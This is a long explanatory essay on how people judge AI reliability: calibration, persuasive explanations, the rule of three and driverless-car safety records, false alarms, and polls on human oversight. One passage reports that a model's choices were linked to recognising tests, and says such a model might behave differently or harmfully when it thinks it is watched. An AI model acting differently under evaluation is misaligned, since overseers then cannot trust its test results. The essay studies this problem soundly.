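Suppose someone rates their confidence in 40 of a model's answers. They are 90% confident in 30, of which 18 (60%) are right, and 60% confident in the other ten, of which five (50%) are right. Their calibration error is 0.75 × 0.30 + 0.25 × 0.10 = 0.25. If the model's own confidence has a calibration error of 0.10 on the same answers, its probabilities contain information about its reliability that the person isn't getting.

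The discrimination gap is the difference between how well the model's confidence and people's confidence separate right answers from wrong ones. The discrimination score is the probability that a randomly chosen right answer received higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so guessing scores 0.5 and perfect discrimination scores 1.

In the main experiments, a total of 301 people in the US estimated the probability that each of 40 answers was right. The answers came from GPT-3.5 or PaLM 2 for multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and from GPT-4o for trivia questions. All three models are now old.

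| | Model's own confidence | People reading default explanations | People reading matched wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calibration error, GPT-3.5 | 0.104 | 0.264 | 0.150 |
| Calibration error, PaLM 2 | 0.154 | 0.291 | 0.225 |
| Calibration error, GPT-4o | 0.141 | 0.165 | 0.111 |
| Discrimination, GPT-3.5 | 0.751 | 0.589 | 0.694 |
| Discrimination, PaLM 2 | 0.746 | 0.602 | 0.652 |
| Discrimination, GPT-4o | 0.781 | 0.593 | 0.689 |

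When people read the models' default explanations, they were only slightly better than chance at telling right answers from wrong ones. They also tended to be overconfident in the models, though the choice of questions probably exaggerated this. The researchers deliberately included many questions on which the models had low confidence, so GPT-4o got 63% of the trivia questions right, compared with 85% of the larger set from which they were drawn. Someone who expected the model to do as well as usual would have looked overconfident.

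Other participants read explanations that varied in length and in how sure they sounded. The long explanations from GPT-3.5 had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34. The briefest had about nine, such as "I am not sure that the answer is [A]." People were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling correct answers from incorrect ones. Across the three models, the average discrimination score, which measures this ability, was 0.54 for the long explanations and 0.57 for the briefest.

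The wording was more useful. People had less confidence in an answer when the model's text expressed doubt, so Steyvers and colleagues simulated the effect of matching the wording to the model's confidence. They kept only the ratings in which the two happened to match, such as "not sure" when the model's probability was low. Both gaps narrowed, as the last column of the table shows. The benefit in practice might be smaller, because this was a simulation and the researchers chose the cut-offs between low, medium and high confidence that worked best on the same data. Other cut-offs also tended to improve on the default explanations.

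Matched wording did not make participants' own answers to the multiple-choice questions more accurate. They could tell that an answer was doubtful but didn't know a better one. That would still be quite useful in a hospital, because a nurse who learns that a flag is doubtful can examine the patient.

### Explanations that reassure

Explanations have at least three uses in safety roles. They can reassure a user, help an affected person contest a decision, or help an expert find a fault. Most experiments measure something close to reassurance, such as stated trust or satisfaction, and a good score on these measures is weak evidence that an explanation serves the other two uses.

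An explanation can satisfy people without telling them anything new. Shymanski and colleagues had 189 Americans practise choosing the age at which imaginary people should start claiming Social Security, the US state pension. After each attempt, one group received an informative explanation of the best choice, another received an explanation with no new information, and a third received none. Everyone then took a test without help. People given the uninformative explanations were as satisfied as those given the informative ones, but they made larger errors on the test than the informative group and did no better than people given no explanation. People given informative explanations also earned more on the test than those given none.

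Shymanski and colleagues also describe a study by Eiband's team of a system that recommended healthy choices, in which empty explanations raised trust as much as real ones. But in an experiment by Bingjie Liu, empty explanations raised trust only when people thought the explanations came from a human. People may be more suspicious of an empty explanation from a machine.

People can come to trust a system more without feeling that they understand it better. *Explanation format does not matter; but explanations do* (2025) reports an experiment with 213 people in which explanations increased overall trust, whether they were pictures, rules or ordinary language. The score for how understandable and predictable the system seemed was one of the few that did not consistently rise.

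However, explanations do not always increase trust. In *How model accuracy and explanation fidelity influence user trust* (2019), they never raised the trust people reported, and they lowered it for the most accurate of three systems. People reported equal trust in that system whether its explanations were faithful or random, but they followed its recommendations more often when the explanations were faithful, a difference that a questionnaire alone would have missed.

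An explanation can also make people less willing to follow good advice. In *The Effect of Interpretable Artificial Intelligence on Repeated Managerial Decision-Making under Uncertainty*, Altintas, Seidmann and colleagues asked people to run an imaginary bread shop. In each of 30 rounds, participants decided how many loaves to order, saw an algorithm's recommendation and chose whether to adopt it. They adopted the recommendation 45.2% of the time when they knew nothing specific about how the algorithm worked, 46.5% when they had read the reasoning behind its design, 39.9% when they had seen the steps of its calculation, and 35.7% when they had received both explanations.

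The algorithm was worth following, since only 52 of the 609 people in the analysis earned more than it did. Altintas and colleagues suggest that seeing the steps made participants think they could do the calculation better themselves. A confident doctor might react the same way to a full explanation of how a sepsis alarm works.

Another group saw the algorithm's running profit beside their own. Their stated trust averaged 4.84 out of 7, compared with 4.09 among people who had no specific information. They adopted only slightly more of the recommendations (48.2%), and that difference could be due to chance. The researchers recruited this group about four months after the others, so the comparison is weaker than one between groups assigned at the same time.

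### Rejecting a wrong answer

For safety, it matters more whether people reject wrong answers. *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology* (Xu, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with 623 lay people, who judged from photographs whether moles were harmless or melanoma, a dangerous skin cancer. The AI was right about 10 of the 12 moles each person saw. Some participants saw only the AI's prediction and confidence. Others also saw a heat map, similar images or an explanation written by a language model.

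The written explanations made both good and bad advice more powerful. When the AI was right, they raised people's accuracy by 13.4 percentage points, compared with 8.6 for the bare prediction. When it was wrong, they lowered accuracy by 21.1 points, compared with 14.6. If *q* is the share of cases in which the AI is right, the written explanation does more good than the bare prediction when

13.4*q* − 21.1(1 − *q*) > 8.6*q* − 14.6(1 − *q*),

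which means when *q* is above about 58%. The AI in the experiment was right 83% of the time, so the explanations helped on average (by 7.7 points, against 4.8), although they made people worse at resisting its errors. The difference between the two averages was not statistically significant. A hospital that looked only at average accuracy might still choose the written explanations, and not notice that they had made the AI's mistakes more dangerous.

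Arguments both for and against an answer may work better. In *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations*, Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati (2026) gave people science and mathematics problems that were too hard for most of them, along with a language model's answers, half of which were wrong. Each of the five groups had 25 people, who earned a bonus for correctly judging whether each answer was right. The published results imply these acceptance rates.

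| What people saw besides the answer | Right answers accepted | Wrong answers accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 61% | 53% |
| The model's full reasoning text | 76% | 55% |
| A summary of that text | 65% | 52% |
| An argument for the answer | 75% | 58% |
| Arguments for and against | 68% | 47% |

Palod and colleagues conclude that one-sided explanations persuade people without informing them. That seems a little too strong, because an argument for the answer raised acceptance of right answers by 14 percentage points and of wrong ones by only five. "False trust", which the paper defines as the share of accepted answers that are wrong, was highest among people who saw no explanation (47.3%) and lowest among those who saw arguments for and against (40.9%), though the second group still accepted nearly half of the wrong answers. With about 100 judgements of wrong answers per group, the difference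 between 58% and 47% could be chance.

Some features of an explanation do seem to help. Palod and colleagues cite work by Kim's team in which explanations made people rely more on both right and wrong answers, while sources and visible inconsistencies made them rely less on wrong ones. Contradictions in the fictitious model Theta's responses also made people more cautious. Perhaps these features help because a lay reader can check a source or notice that two sentences conflict, but has little way to test fluent reasoning.

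### Experts looking for faults

Experts can test an explanation against their own knowledge. Xu's team also asked 153 primary care doctors to diagnose skin diseases from photographs, a much harder task than judging moles. Without AI, the doctors' first choice was right only 11.5% of the time. Advice from an AI that was right in about 79% of cases raised this by 21.5 percentage points. Wrong advice had almost no effect on their accuracy. In Zewe's article about the study, *The benefits of medical AI assistance vary based on user expertise*, the study's lead author suggests that doctors already have a diagnosis in mind and check the AI against it, whereas lay people may use the explanation to form an opinion.

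The doctors' resistance to errors is weak evidence that expertise offers some protection, because an accuracy of 11.5% can't fall very far. Bad advice may have changed many diagnoses that were wrong anyway. Better evidence comes from 320 medical students, who did the same task and deferred to the AI more than the doctors did.

It isn't clear that explanations added to this protection. Doctors gained 17.7 points with the language model's explanations and about 25.8 with the prediction alone, though this difference could be due to chance. Doctors' confidence did track their accuracy better with the written explanations (a correlation of 0.49) than without AI (0.08). But when doctors saw the AI's advice before making their own diagnosis, the share who deferred to it completely rose most in the group with written explanations, by 19 points.

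Recognizing a wrong diagnosis is also different from finding why a model makes mistakes. An engineer auditing a sepsis alarm wants to know whether it relies on something that will mislead it at another hospital. *The Allure of Simplicity* argues that this risk is one of the main reasons to care about opaque medical models, and that the most promising remedy is to build models people can interpret from the start. The argument is sensible and fits Cynthia Rudin's point that developers who understand a model can correct errors in its data. But neither Xu's team nor Palod's gave experts a faulty model and measured whether explanations helped them find the fault, so the case for using explanations this way rests more on reasoning than on experiments.

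### Contesting a decision

Someone who wants to challenge a decision needs to know which facts it depended on and whether those facts are right. The British jurors wanted explanations for job applicants and offenders partly for this reason, and some legal rights to an explanation have the same purpose. The evidence that explanations help people challenge decisions is only indirect. The pension experiment showed that informative explanations can help people make better choices later, but nobody in it had to appeal a decision.

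The same experiment suggests that satisfaction ratings may be a poor way to judge explanations meant for this purpose. If a bank asked rejected borrowers whether they were satisfied with its explanations, the empty ones might score as well as the informative ones. A better test would be to give people decisions that contain known errors and count how many they successfully challenge.

An explanation is also useless for an appeal if it is false. Suppose a bank's model rejects a borrower because of her address, but the explanation cites her income. She may spend weeks proving that her income is higher than the bank thought and still be rejected.

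### A model's account of its own reasoning

Many language models now produce a long reasoning text before they answer, but current research does not support treating this text as a reliable record of how they reached the answer. Palod and colleagues cite studies in which the reasoning text did not faithfully represent the model's computation, and others in which it did not need to be meaningful for the answer to be right. Users may not see the full text either, since OpenAI, Google and Anthropic seem to show summaries instead. A model can also write an explanation after the answer, to justify it.

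In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations*, Sun (2026) distinguishes three easily confused qualities of explanations. An explanation is plausible if people find it coherent and understandable, and useful if it helps them do what they are trying to do. It is faithful if it reflects the process that produced the output, which a persuasive explanation may not do at all.

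An explanation is faithful if it describes how the system actually reached its answer. For some purposes this doesn't matter. A mathematician can check a proof line by line without knowing how the model found it, and a doctor can check whether the blood pressure mentioned in an explanation is low. But faithfulness matters when we want to predict what a system will do next. Suppose an AI guard blocks a request and explains that the request names a poison. That may be a good reason, but if the guard was actually responding to an odd turn of phrase, it could miss the same request in plainer words.

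One way to test whether an explanation is faithful is to change the input and see whether the output changes. Sun describes methods that do this by deleting or replacing words. If the guard still blocks the request after someone removes the name of the poison, the name was not necessary for the decision, even if the explanation cited it. An engineer with access to the guard can run this test thousands of times, but a member of the public who sees only the explanation can't run it and probably can't judge faithfulness by reading. In work by Sharma and colleagues that Palod's team cites, people who saw responses one at a time rated those with unfaithful explanations as no less trustworthy than those with faithful ones.

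## What a record of past performance shows and how people read it

Someone who can't tell whether an explanation is faithful can still check how often the system has been right. This takes no knowledge of how the machine works, so it suits both lay people and regulators. But a record has to be very long to rule out rare disasters, and it can lose its value when the system or its surroundings change. People also tend to read a machine's record as if it were a person's, so they misjudge how it will fail.

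### How much a clean record proves

Suppose a system has done its job *n* times without failing. It may be very safe, or it may have been lucky. If the probability of failure is *p* each time and the trials are independent, the probability of no failures at all is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. The usual 95% standard rules out any value of *p* that would make this probability less than 5%. The largest value that remains satisfies

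(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms of both sides gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is almost exactly −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is very close to −*p*, so

*p* ≈ 3/*n*.

By the rule of three, if a system has handled *n* cases without a failure, the 95% upper confidence limit on its failure rate is about 3/*n*. An alarm that has caught 300 cases of sepsis in a row could therefore still be missing one in a hundred. If the true rate were higher than that, a run this long without a failure would happen less than 5% of the time. This doesn't mean that there is a 95% chance that the true rate is below 3/*n*.

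Kalra and Paddock applied this reasoning to driverless cars in *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report for the research organisation RAND. The United States had 1.09 road deaths per 100 million miles in 2013, and dividing 3 by that rate gives about 275 million miles. A hundred cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need 12.5 years to cover that distance. If nobody died, the result would show only that the cars were no deadlier than human drivers.

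Real cars will sometimes kill people, and then the distances become much longer. To estimate a death rate to within 20%, researchers need to observe about (1.96/0.2)² = 96 deaths, which at the human rate takes 8.8 billion miles. Showing that a car is better than human drivers is also slow. If *H* is the human death rate and *λ* the car's true rate, the difference should become statistically clear after about

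*λ* × (1.645/(*H* − *λ*))²

miles. For a car that is 20% safer than human drivers, that is about 5 billion miles. Kalra and Paddock conclude that developers cannot prove a car's safety by test-driving alone before they sell it.

Less serious events are easier to study because they are more common. Human drivers have 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. By the rule of three, a car would have to drive only about 4 million miles without an injury, or 1.6 million without a crash, to show with 95% confidence that its rate is lower. But a car that rarely crashes could still have an unusual fault that kills people at high speed, so a good record on small crashes is only indirect evidence about deaths.

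People also have reasons to trust or distrust a car before it has driven anywhere. In *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a post to an engineers' mailing list, a researcher objects that Kalra and Paddock ignore everything about a car except its miles. The researcher's own team asks how much safe driving adds to the confidence people already had. Suppose a car is either ten times safer than human drivers or twice as dangerous, and it has driven 100 million miles without a death. Someone who first thought the two equally likely should now be about 89% confident that the car is the safe kind, and someone who started at 90% should now be about 99% confident. A company and its critics can therefore draw different conclusions from the same record without either misreading it. The researcher warns that strong claims remain hard to prove even with this method.

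### Alarms for rare events

The sepsis alarm raised more false alarms than true ones, and the imbalance can be far greater when the danger is rarer. Suppose an AI guard screens requests to a chatbot, and one request in 10,000 is a real attempt to do harm. The guard flags 95% of the harmful requests and wrongly flags 1% of the others. Out of a million requests, it flags 95 of the 100 harmful ones and 9,999 of the 999,900 harmless ones. Only 95 of its 10,094 alarms, or 0.94%, are real.

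The developer could still advertise the guard as 99% accurate, because it classifies about 990,000 of the million requests correctly. A guard that never raised an alarm would be even more accurate, at 99.99%. When the danger is this rare, overall accuracy is almost no help in judging whether a guard is useful, so anyone evaluating one needs the detection rate and the false-alarm rate separately.

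An alarm that is usually false can still be useful. A flag raises the probability that a request is harmful about 94-fold, and a person or another system can then look more closely. If a second check had the same error rates and made unrelated mistakes, it would flag about 90 of the harmful requests and 100 harmless ones, so nearly half of the remaining alarms would be real. It would also miss about five harmful requests that the first check caught. But two AI models with similar training may well make the same mistakes, which would make the second check less helpful.

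After a million requests, the guard's owners know its false-alarm rate very precisely because they have seen thousands of false alarms. Their estimate of its detection rate is less precise because it rests on at most 100 harmful requests. They may also never learn about the five that got through, in which case their records would show 95 attacks, all detected. Developers can plant their own attacks so that they can count the misses, but this only measures how well the guard stops attacks they thought of.

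### When old results stop being evidence

All these calculations assume that future trials will resemble past ones. Thomas (2016), in *How Many Miles of Driving Would It Take*, made this point to a fellow engineer who had read RAND's graph as requiring a million miles, or 10,000 miles from each of 100 cars, to match the human crash rate. Thomas added that the cars must encounter the same conditions as the human drivers, and equally often. A million miles on dry suburban roads are poor evidence of how a car will perform in snow, just as one hospital's results with an alarm may not hold at another.

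The trials are also less independent than the rule of three requires. A thousand cars can drive as far in one day as a single car drives in almost three years, but they all drive in that day's weather and run the same software. If the software can't recognise some unusual obstacle, every car in the fleet has the same fault, and it won't show until one of them meets the obstacle.

Changes to the system cause a similar problem. Strictly, a developer who updates a car's software should start counting miles again. In practice, some of the old evidence carries over if the change is small, and *Autonomous Vehicle Safety* mentions later work on how to allow for changes to a car or its use. But a company that corrects a fault after a crash makes the car safer and its record less relevant. The problem is worse for general-purpose models, because developers replace them often and users keep finding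 new uses for them.

A record can also mislead if the system behaves differently when someone is testing it, as many drivers do when they see a police car. Researchers use the term "evaluation awareness" for an AI model's ability to recognise a test. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026), a post on the forum LessWrong, discusses Anthropic's model Claude Mythos 5.2. Anthropic analysed transcripts from one set of automated tests and, in 43% of them, linked a choice the model made to internal signs that it was treating the situation as a test. The figure for an earlier model, Opus 5.5, was 36%. An AI judge assigned these scores, so they are estimates. cheema mainly complains that Anthropic published little about how this awareness changed the model's behaviour. A model that suspects a test might act more carefully than usual, or it might do something harmful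 because it thinks the victims are imaginary. Until someone measures the effect, we don't know whether the results make the model look safer or more dangerous than it is.

Suppose a model passes 1,000 safety tests without a failure, but signs that it is being tested influence its behaviour in 430 of them. At most 570 of the tests are evidence about ordinary use, so the upper bound on the failure rate rises from 0.3% to about 0.53%. Even that bound may be too low, because the tests it doesn't recognise as tests may differ from real use in other ways. Running more tests of the same kind would not solve the problem. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests models before their release, reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

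### Expecting a machine's abilities to resemble a person's

If a colleague can do multivariable calculus, we can assume that they can add. Dreyfuss and Raux (2024), in *Human Learning about AI*, propose that people make the same kind of assumption about machines, expecting tasks that are hard for humans to be hard for AI too. They call this human projection. People who do this also learn more from some results than from others. Suppose a weak student fails an easy question 30% of the time and a strong one 2% of the time, while on a hard question the figures are 90% and 50%. The weak student is 15 times as likely as the strong one to fail the easy question, but less than twice as likely to fail the hard one, so a teacher is right to worry more about the easy mistake. This reasoning works for a machine only if the same questions are easy for it.

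Dreyfuss and Raux gave ChatGPT 3.5, now a very old model, 414 problems from school mathematics tests. It got 82% right, compared with 67% for the average person, and its success had no correlation with how many people failed each problem. Participants who had to predict its answers still relied on how hard the problems were for people. When the share of people who failed a problem was ten percentage points higher, predictions fell by 6.5 points for a randomly chosen human and by 3.2 points for ChatGPT. Participants seem to have realised that the machine was different, but adjusted only about half as much as they should have. They also lowered their expectations more after seeing it fail an easy problem than a hard one.

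In another experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether experience corrects this. Participants assigned 60 mathematics problems, one at a time, to either humans or an AI and saw whether their choice succeeded. Humans solved more of the easy problems (78% against 66%), and the AI solved far more of the hard ones (66% against 23%). The best policy was to use humans for the easy problems and the AI for the hard ones, which would solve 72% overall, compared with 66% for using the AI for everything. At the end, 34% of participants chose the AI for everything when it had a name and a chatty manner, compared with 15% when the researchers presented it as a black box. With the humanlike AI, 55% chose the best policy, compared with 73% with the black box.

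The groups had only 59 and 58 people, and the researchers chose success rates that made it tempting to use the AI for everything. But the result suggests that a friendly manner may make it harder for people to notice which tasks the machine is bad at, even if it does little to increase reliance overall, as in the companion-video experiment.

Projection can also make people reject a good system. Dreyfuss and Raux showed 905 current or expecting parents real mistakes by Dewey, a chatbot that answers questions about parenting. The answers were all equally useless, but some were more reasonable than others. For example, if a parent asks which car seat to buy, advice on where to install it is more reasonable than advice on baby food. Trust fell 75% more after the unreasonable mistakes. Of the parents who had seen unreasonable mistakes, 39% chose to receive a link to the chatbot and 1.3% went on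 to use it, compared with 49% and 3.3% of those who had seen reasonable ones.

Dreyfuss and Raux consider the harsher reaction a mistake, since most of Dewey's answers were very useful and a strange error reveals less about a machine's general ability than about a person's. This seems right for parenting advice. In a safety role, however, strange errors can be worse than ordinary ones even if they are no more frequent, because the person supervising the machine can't anticipate them. A nurse knows to double-check when a patient's symptoms are ambiguous, but may not do so when the case is obvious.

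People may also consider how hard a task was when they judge a machine's mistakes. *How humans evaluate AI systems for person detection in automatic train operation* (2025) suggests that people might forgive a driverless train's vision system more readily for missing someone in poor light or half hidden than for missing someone in plain view. A safety engineer would presumably care about both kinds of miss, since the person on the track is equally in danger.

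People can misjudge language models even more easily, because the same model does so many things. Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024), in *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, collected 18,972 judgements about questions from 79 kinds of test. Each participant estimated how likely an unnamed model was to answer a question correctly, saw how it had answered a different question, and could then revise the estimate. Most randomly chosen pairs of questions led to no revision, so the researchers increasingly looked for pairs that did. According to a statistical model of the judgements, people would revise 46% of the time after a wrong answer and 32% of the time after a right one.

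Vafa and colleagues point out that a better model can therefore give worse results. Suppose one model can do only arithmetic, while another can do arithmetic and multivariable calculus but not single-variable calculus. The second model is at least as good at every subject. But if people correctly use the first only for arithmetic and use the second equally for all three subjects, the first will always be right and the second will be wrong a third of the time.

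To look for this effect in real models, the researchers scored eight of them with the formula

*yb* + *α*(1 − *y*)(1 − *b*),

where *y* is 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong, and *b* is a person's predicted confidence in it. The score rewards confidence in right answers and doubt about wrong ones, and a larger *α* gives more weight to the wrong ones. GPT-4 scored highest when the two mattered equally. It scored lowest when wrong answers mattered 99 times as much, which suits someone who would use a model only if at least 99% sure of it. But its score was 0.379 and the best was 0.392, from a small model called Alpaca, so the disadvantage was slight. The confidence figures also came from the researchers' statistical model of human judgement, and all eight language models are out of date. The experiment is better evidence of how people generalise than of which models mislead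 them most.

More experience might not correct these expectations. *Capturing Humans' Mental Models of AI* (2023) found that people expected an AI's various abilities to be highly correlated even after seeing evidence that they weren't. A hospital whose sepsis alarm has worked well may therefore be too quick to trust the same company's stroke software.

### From one system's failure to another's

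People also judge machines by the failures of other machines. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) reports 13 studies with 3,724 participants. Some participants read a news story about an algorithm in Arkansas that had wrongly cut a disabled woman's home care from 56 hours a week to 32. Others read the same story with a person in place of the algorithm. Participants then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations in Kentucky. The average was 5.32 out of 7 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was about the same in a sample matched to the US population and in a sample of people who worked or had trained in technology.

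Longoni and colleagues attribute this to a belief that algorithms are all alike. In a later study, participants rated algorithms doing such work as more similar to each other (5.60 out of 7) than people doing it (4.46), and this difference statistically accounted for most of the gap in expected failures. Knowing more about AI made no difference. The gap also didn't depend on different guesses about how often algorithms and people fail, since all participants had read that 35–40% of unemployment benefit calculations were inaccurate. When the researchers told participants that the algorithms had little in common, the gap disappeared.

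Whether this generalisation is a mistake depends on whether the systems share faults. Software that two states bought from different companies is unlikely to share a fault, and Longoni and colleagues think this is the usual situation in government. But the cars in a driverless fleet do share faults, and many products depend on the same few language models. A person who becomes wary of one chatbot after hearing that another gave dangerous advice may be right, because both may use the same model, even if the person doesn't know this. The public could judge this better only if companies revealed which model each product uses.

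People also seem to trust good news about AI less than other good news. Nikolova and Angrisani (2025), in *The Impact of Learning about AI Advancements on Trust*, had 1,491 Americans read about advances in linguistics, medicine and dating. Those who read about AI advances trusted them less than the others trusted non-AI advances, though the gap was smallest in medicine. The two groups read about different inventions, so differences between the inventions may explain some of the gap.

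### How safe a driverless car has to be

Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, found that most people want a driverless car to be much safer than a human driver before they will ride in it, so a record showing that it is slightly safer may not persuade them. In three studies with 4,566 Americans in total, participants stated how safe a car would have to be. Only 11% would accept a driverless car that had 10% fewer accidents than the average driver.

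Part of the reason is that people compare the car with themselves. In one survey, the median participant claimed to be a safer driver than 76% of Americans, and those who rated themselves higher demanded more of the car. The other part is that people demand more of a machine than of a human driver. In the largest experiment to use this percentile scale, participants on average wanted a driverless taxi to be safer than 79% of drivers, but a human taxi driver to be safer than only 68%. They were strict with both, but required 11 percentile points more of the machine.

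Shariff and colleagues tried to lower these demands by telling half the participants that most people overrate themselves. Those participants' ratings of their own driving fell from the 73rd percentile to the 61st. They also became less demanding of human taxi drivers, but not of driverless taxis. People's confidence in their own driving therefore can't fully explain the high standard they set for machines.

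Another possible cause is betrayal aversion, a particular dislike of being harmed by things that are supposed to protect us. Shariff and colleagues describe work by Koehler and Gershoff in which people chose a vaccine with a 2% chance of failing over one with a 1% chance of failing but a 0.01% chance of causing harm. Companies that advertise driverless cars as lifesavers may make each death seem like a betrayal. Shariff and colleagues therefore suspect that the industry has emphasized safety too much in its publicity.

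Some of the demand for extra safety is reasonable, because "safer than the average driver" is a weaker assurance than it sounds. Kalra and Paddock report that alcohol was a factor in 41% of fatal crashes. If people drive drunk for only a small share of all miles, a sober driver's rate of fatal crashes could be as much as 40% below the average, although sober people also die in crashes that drunk drivers cause. For someone who never drinks and drives, a car that is 10% safer than average might be more dangerous than driving themselves. This doesn't justify the median participant's demand, since half of all drivers must be below the 50th percentile.

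Shariff and colleagues cite a RAND estimate that introducing self-driving cars when they are 10% safer than the average driver, instead of waiting until they are nearly perfect, would save hundreds of thousands of lives over 30 years. RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* adds that widespread use would let the cars drive more miles, learn faster and improve sooner. The estimate assumes that people will use the cars and that the improvements will arrive. The cars would also have to be in widespread use before anyone could prove they were 10% safer, because the proof requires billions of miles of driving.

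These findings seem to conflict with an experiment on court and bank decisions. In *Public Attitudes on Performance for Algorithmic and Human Decision-Makers*, Bansak and Paulson showed about 9,000 Americans pairs of decision-makers, some human and some algorithmic, and asked which they preferred for deciding whom to release before trial or whom to give a loan. Participants saw how often released defendants committed crimes or borrowers defaulted, and how often each decision-maker wrongly turned down white and minority defendants or applicants. On average, participants preferred a human to an algorithm with the same results. But each measure of performance influenced their choices about as much for algorithms as for humans.

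The preference for humans came largely from people who believed that humans perform better in the real world. A roughly equal number believed the opposite and tended to prefer algorithms. This suggests that people in the driving surveys who ask for a driverless car at the 79th percentile may want the same real safety they want from a human driver, but expect the machine's published figure to be exaggerated. If so, a more believable record would reduce the demand, whereas a true double standard would persist regardless of the evidence. Shariff's studies can't separate the two explanations, because they didn't ask whether participants believed the figures. The situations also differ, because passengers risk their own lives, while Bansak and Paulson's participants were judging decisions about strangers.

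### Driverless taxis and hurricane forecasts

The early history of driverless cars shows how hard it can be to interpret a short record. Between 2009 and 2015, Google's test cars drove about 1.3 million miles and had 11 crashes, according to Kalra and Paddock. That is about 850 per 100 million miles, more than four times the rate of reported crashes for human drivers. But seven of the 11 were too minor to require an official report, and human drivers don't report many of their small crashes. Blanco and colleagues allowed for such differences and found that the cars might have fewer crashes that only damaged property, but they could not determine whether the cars injured fewer people. Two of the 11 crashes involved an injury, which is consistent with a true injury rate anywhere from about 19 to 556 per 100 million miles, a range that includes the human rate of 77.

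Public opinion of driverless cars changed much faster than their safety statistics. The American Automobile Association found that the share of Americans too afraid to ride in one rose from 63% in October 2017 to 73% in April 2018. Shariff and colleagues link the rise to deaths in crashes involving Uber's and Tesla's technology, and note that none of the year's roughly 37,000 other American road deaths received nearly as much attention.

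The public's reaction was partly reasonable, though. If self-driving cars killed people at the same rate as human drivers, a fleet would have only about a 10% chance of killing anyone in 10 million miles. A death that early is therefore some evidence that the cars are more dangerous than human drivers, although driving that far without one would have been hardly any evidence that they were safe. If the public made a mistake, it was treating a crash by one company's car as evidence about every other company's.

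A large driverless taxi fleet can offer better evidence. Over 100 million miles, human drivers would have about 77 reported injuries. If the fleet had 20, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 12 to 31, well below 77. But a fleet with the same death rate as human drivers would have a 34% chance of covering that distance without a death. The company could truthfully report a large reduction in injuries and still have little evidence about deaths, which are probably what a nervous passenger has in mind.

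A self-driving taxi that operates only in certain cities should also be compared with human drivers on the same streets, because the national death rate includes fast rural roads and motorcycles, which have about 23 deaths per 100 million miles. Few passengers will check such details. Many would rather see other people ride safely first, and a few uneventful trips by friends may persuade them more than 100 million miles of data, although those trips provide almost no evidence about the risk of fatal crashes.

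A record is much easier to build in hurricane forecasting. US forecasters adopted AI models after comparing their results with those of older models season by season. Forecasters issue a new forecast for each storm every six hours, and within days everyone can see where the storm went. The size of each error is also informative, whereas a taxi journey without a crash reveals very little about how close it came to one. The comparison need not put anyone at risk, because forecasters can run the AI alongside the older models and ignore its forecasts until they have proved accurate.

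A single season can provide evidence about which of two models is better. Suppose an AI model predicts the paths of 12 of a season's 15 storms better than an older model does. If the two were equally good, the AI model would do at least this well less than 2% of the time. Counting storms makes more sense than counting individual forecasts, because a model that misjudges a storm on Monday will often misjudge it on Tuesday for the same reason.

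Forecasters are also unusually well placed to use this record. If they see that a model predicts a storm's path well but its strength badly, they can use it only for the path. Many of Dreyfuss and Raux's participants failed to make this kind of choice. The record includes few storms that behave very strangely, and those may be the ones that kill the most people. But forecasters can run an older model beside the new one for another season at little cost, while a taxi company can't send the same passenger on the same journey twice, once with each kind of driver.

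## Human oversight as a reassurance

A record that proves a machine safe can take years to build, and people may still not believe it. Human oversight, in which a person can review, correct or stop the machine, is simpler and very popular in polls. But experiments suggest that people often can't tell when a machine is wrong, and an overseer who can't tell adds little safety.

### What people ask for

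*Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) describes a poll of 2,140 US adults by AP-NORC, a research centre run by the Associated Press and the University of Chicago's NORC. About eight in ten said it was "extremely" or "very" important for the government to ensure AI stays under human control, according to Fortune's *64% of Americans think AI is moving too fast* (2026). Democrats and Republicans gave similar answers.

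The AP-NORC figure is weak evidence about how people want a hospital to use a sepsis alarm, because "human control" could mean that a doctor checks every scan or that AI never overpowers humanity. A truck driver interviewed for the Fortune article mentioned the film *Terminator*. Some respondents may have been thinking of the dangers covered in the Future of Life Institute's *FLI Advanced AI Survey Analysis* (2025), in which just under two-thirds of US adults supported pausing the development of advanced AI until someone proves it safe. The institute campaigns on those dangers.

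For *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Quinnipiac University Poll asked 1,397 US adults more specifically what they would rely on "if it were proven that an AI tool is more accurate than a human" at reading medical scans. Most (81%) chose "a combination of both AI and a human", while 14% preferred a human alone and 3% AI alone. Brian O'Neill, a computer scientist at Quinnipiac, interprets this as a lack of trust in AI. But the question didn't specify how accurate the combination would be, and many respondents may have assumed that two readers would catch more problems than one.

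For some decisions, many people reject AI even with human oversight. Rutgers' *Americans Use Artificial Intelligence, but They Don’t Want It in Charge* describes an online survey of 5,154 US adults in July 2026. Fewer than one in ten would let an unsupervised AI decide who gets a job, a loan, a college place or parole, or whose medical procedure comes first. Depending on the decision, 45–54% wanted no AI involved. If a person made the final decision, 34% would let AI assist with hiring and 26% with parole. In Nussberger's surveys, by contrast, people wanted explanations equally from systems that advise and systems that decide.

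People outside the United States also want a human in charge. Danish adults in Ploug's choice experiment gave more weight to a physician's final responsibility than to any other factor, and patients in Busch's survey of 43 countries preferred physician-led decisions.

### Three reasons for wanting a person involved

People may want a person involved because a person understands the situation, would notice an absurd result, or can take responsibility. Each reason justifies a different kind of oversight, but a doctor at the bedside satisfies all three, so it is hard to tell from polls which one people have in mind.

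To reassure people who care about understanding, an overseer must know the case and take a real part in every decision. A patient who thinks this way will want the nurse who examined her to respond to the sepsis alarm. A reviewer in a distant office who sees the same figures as the software won't reassure her much.

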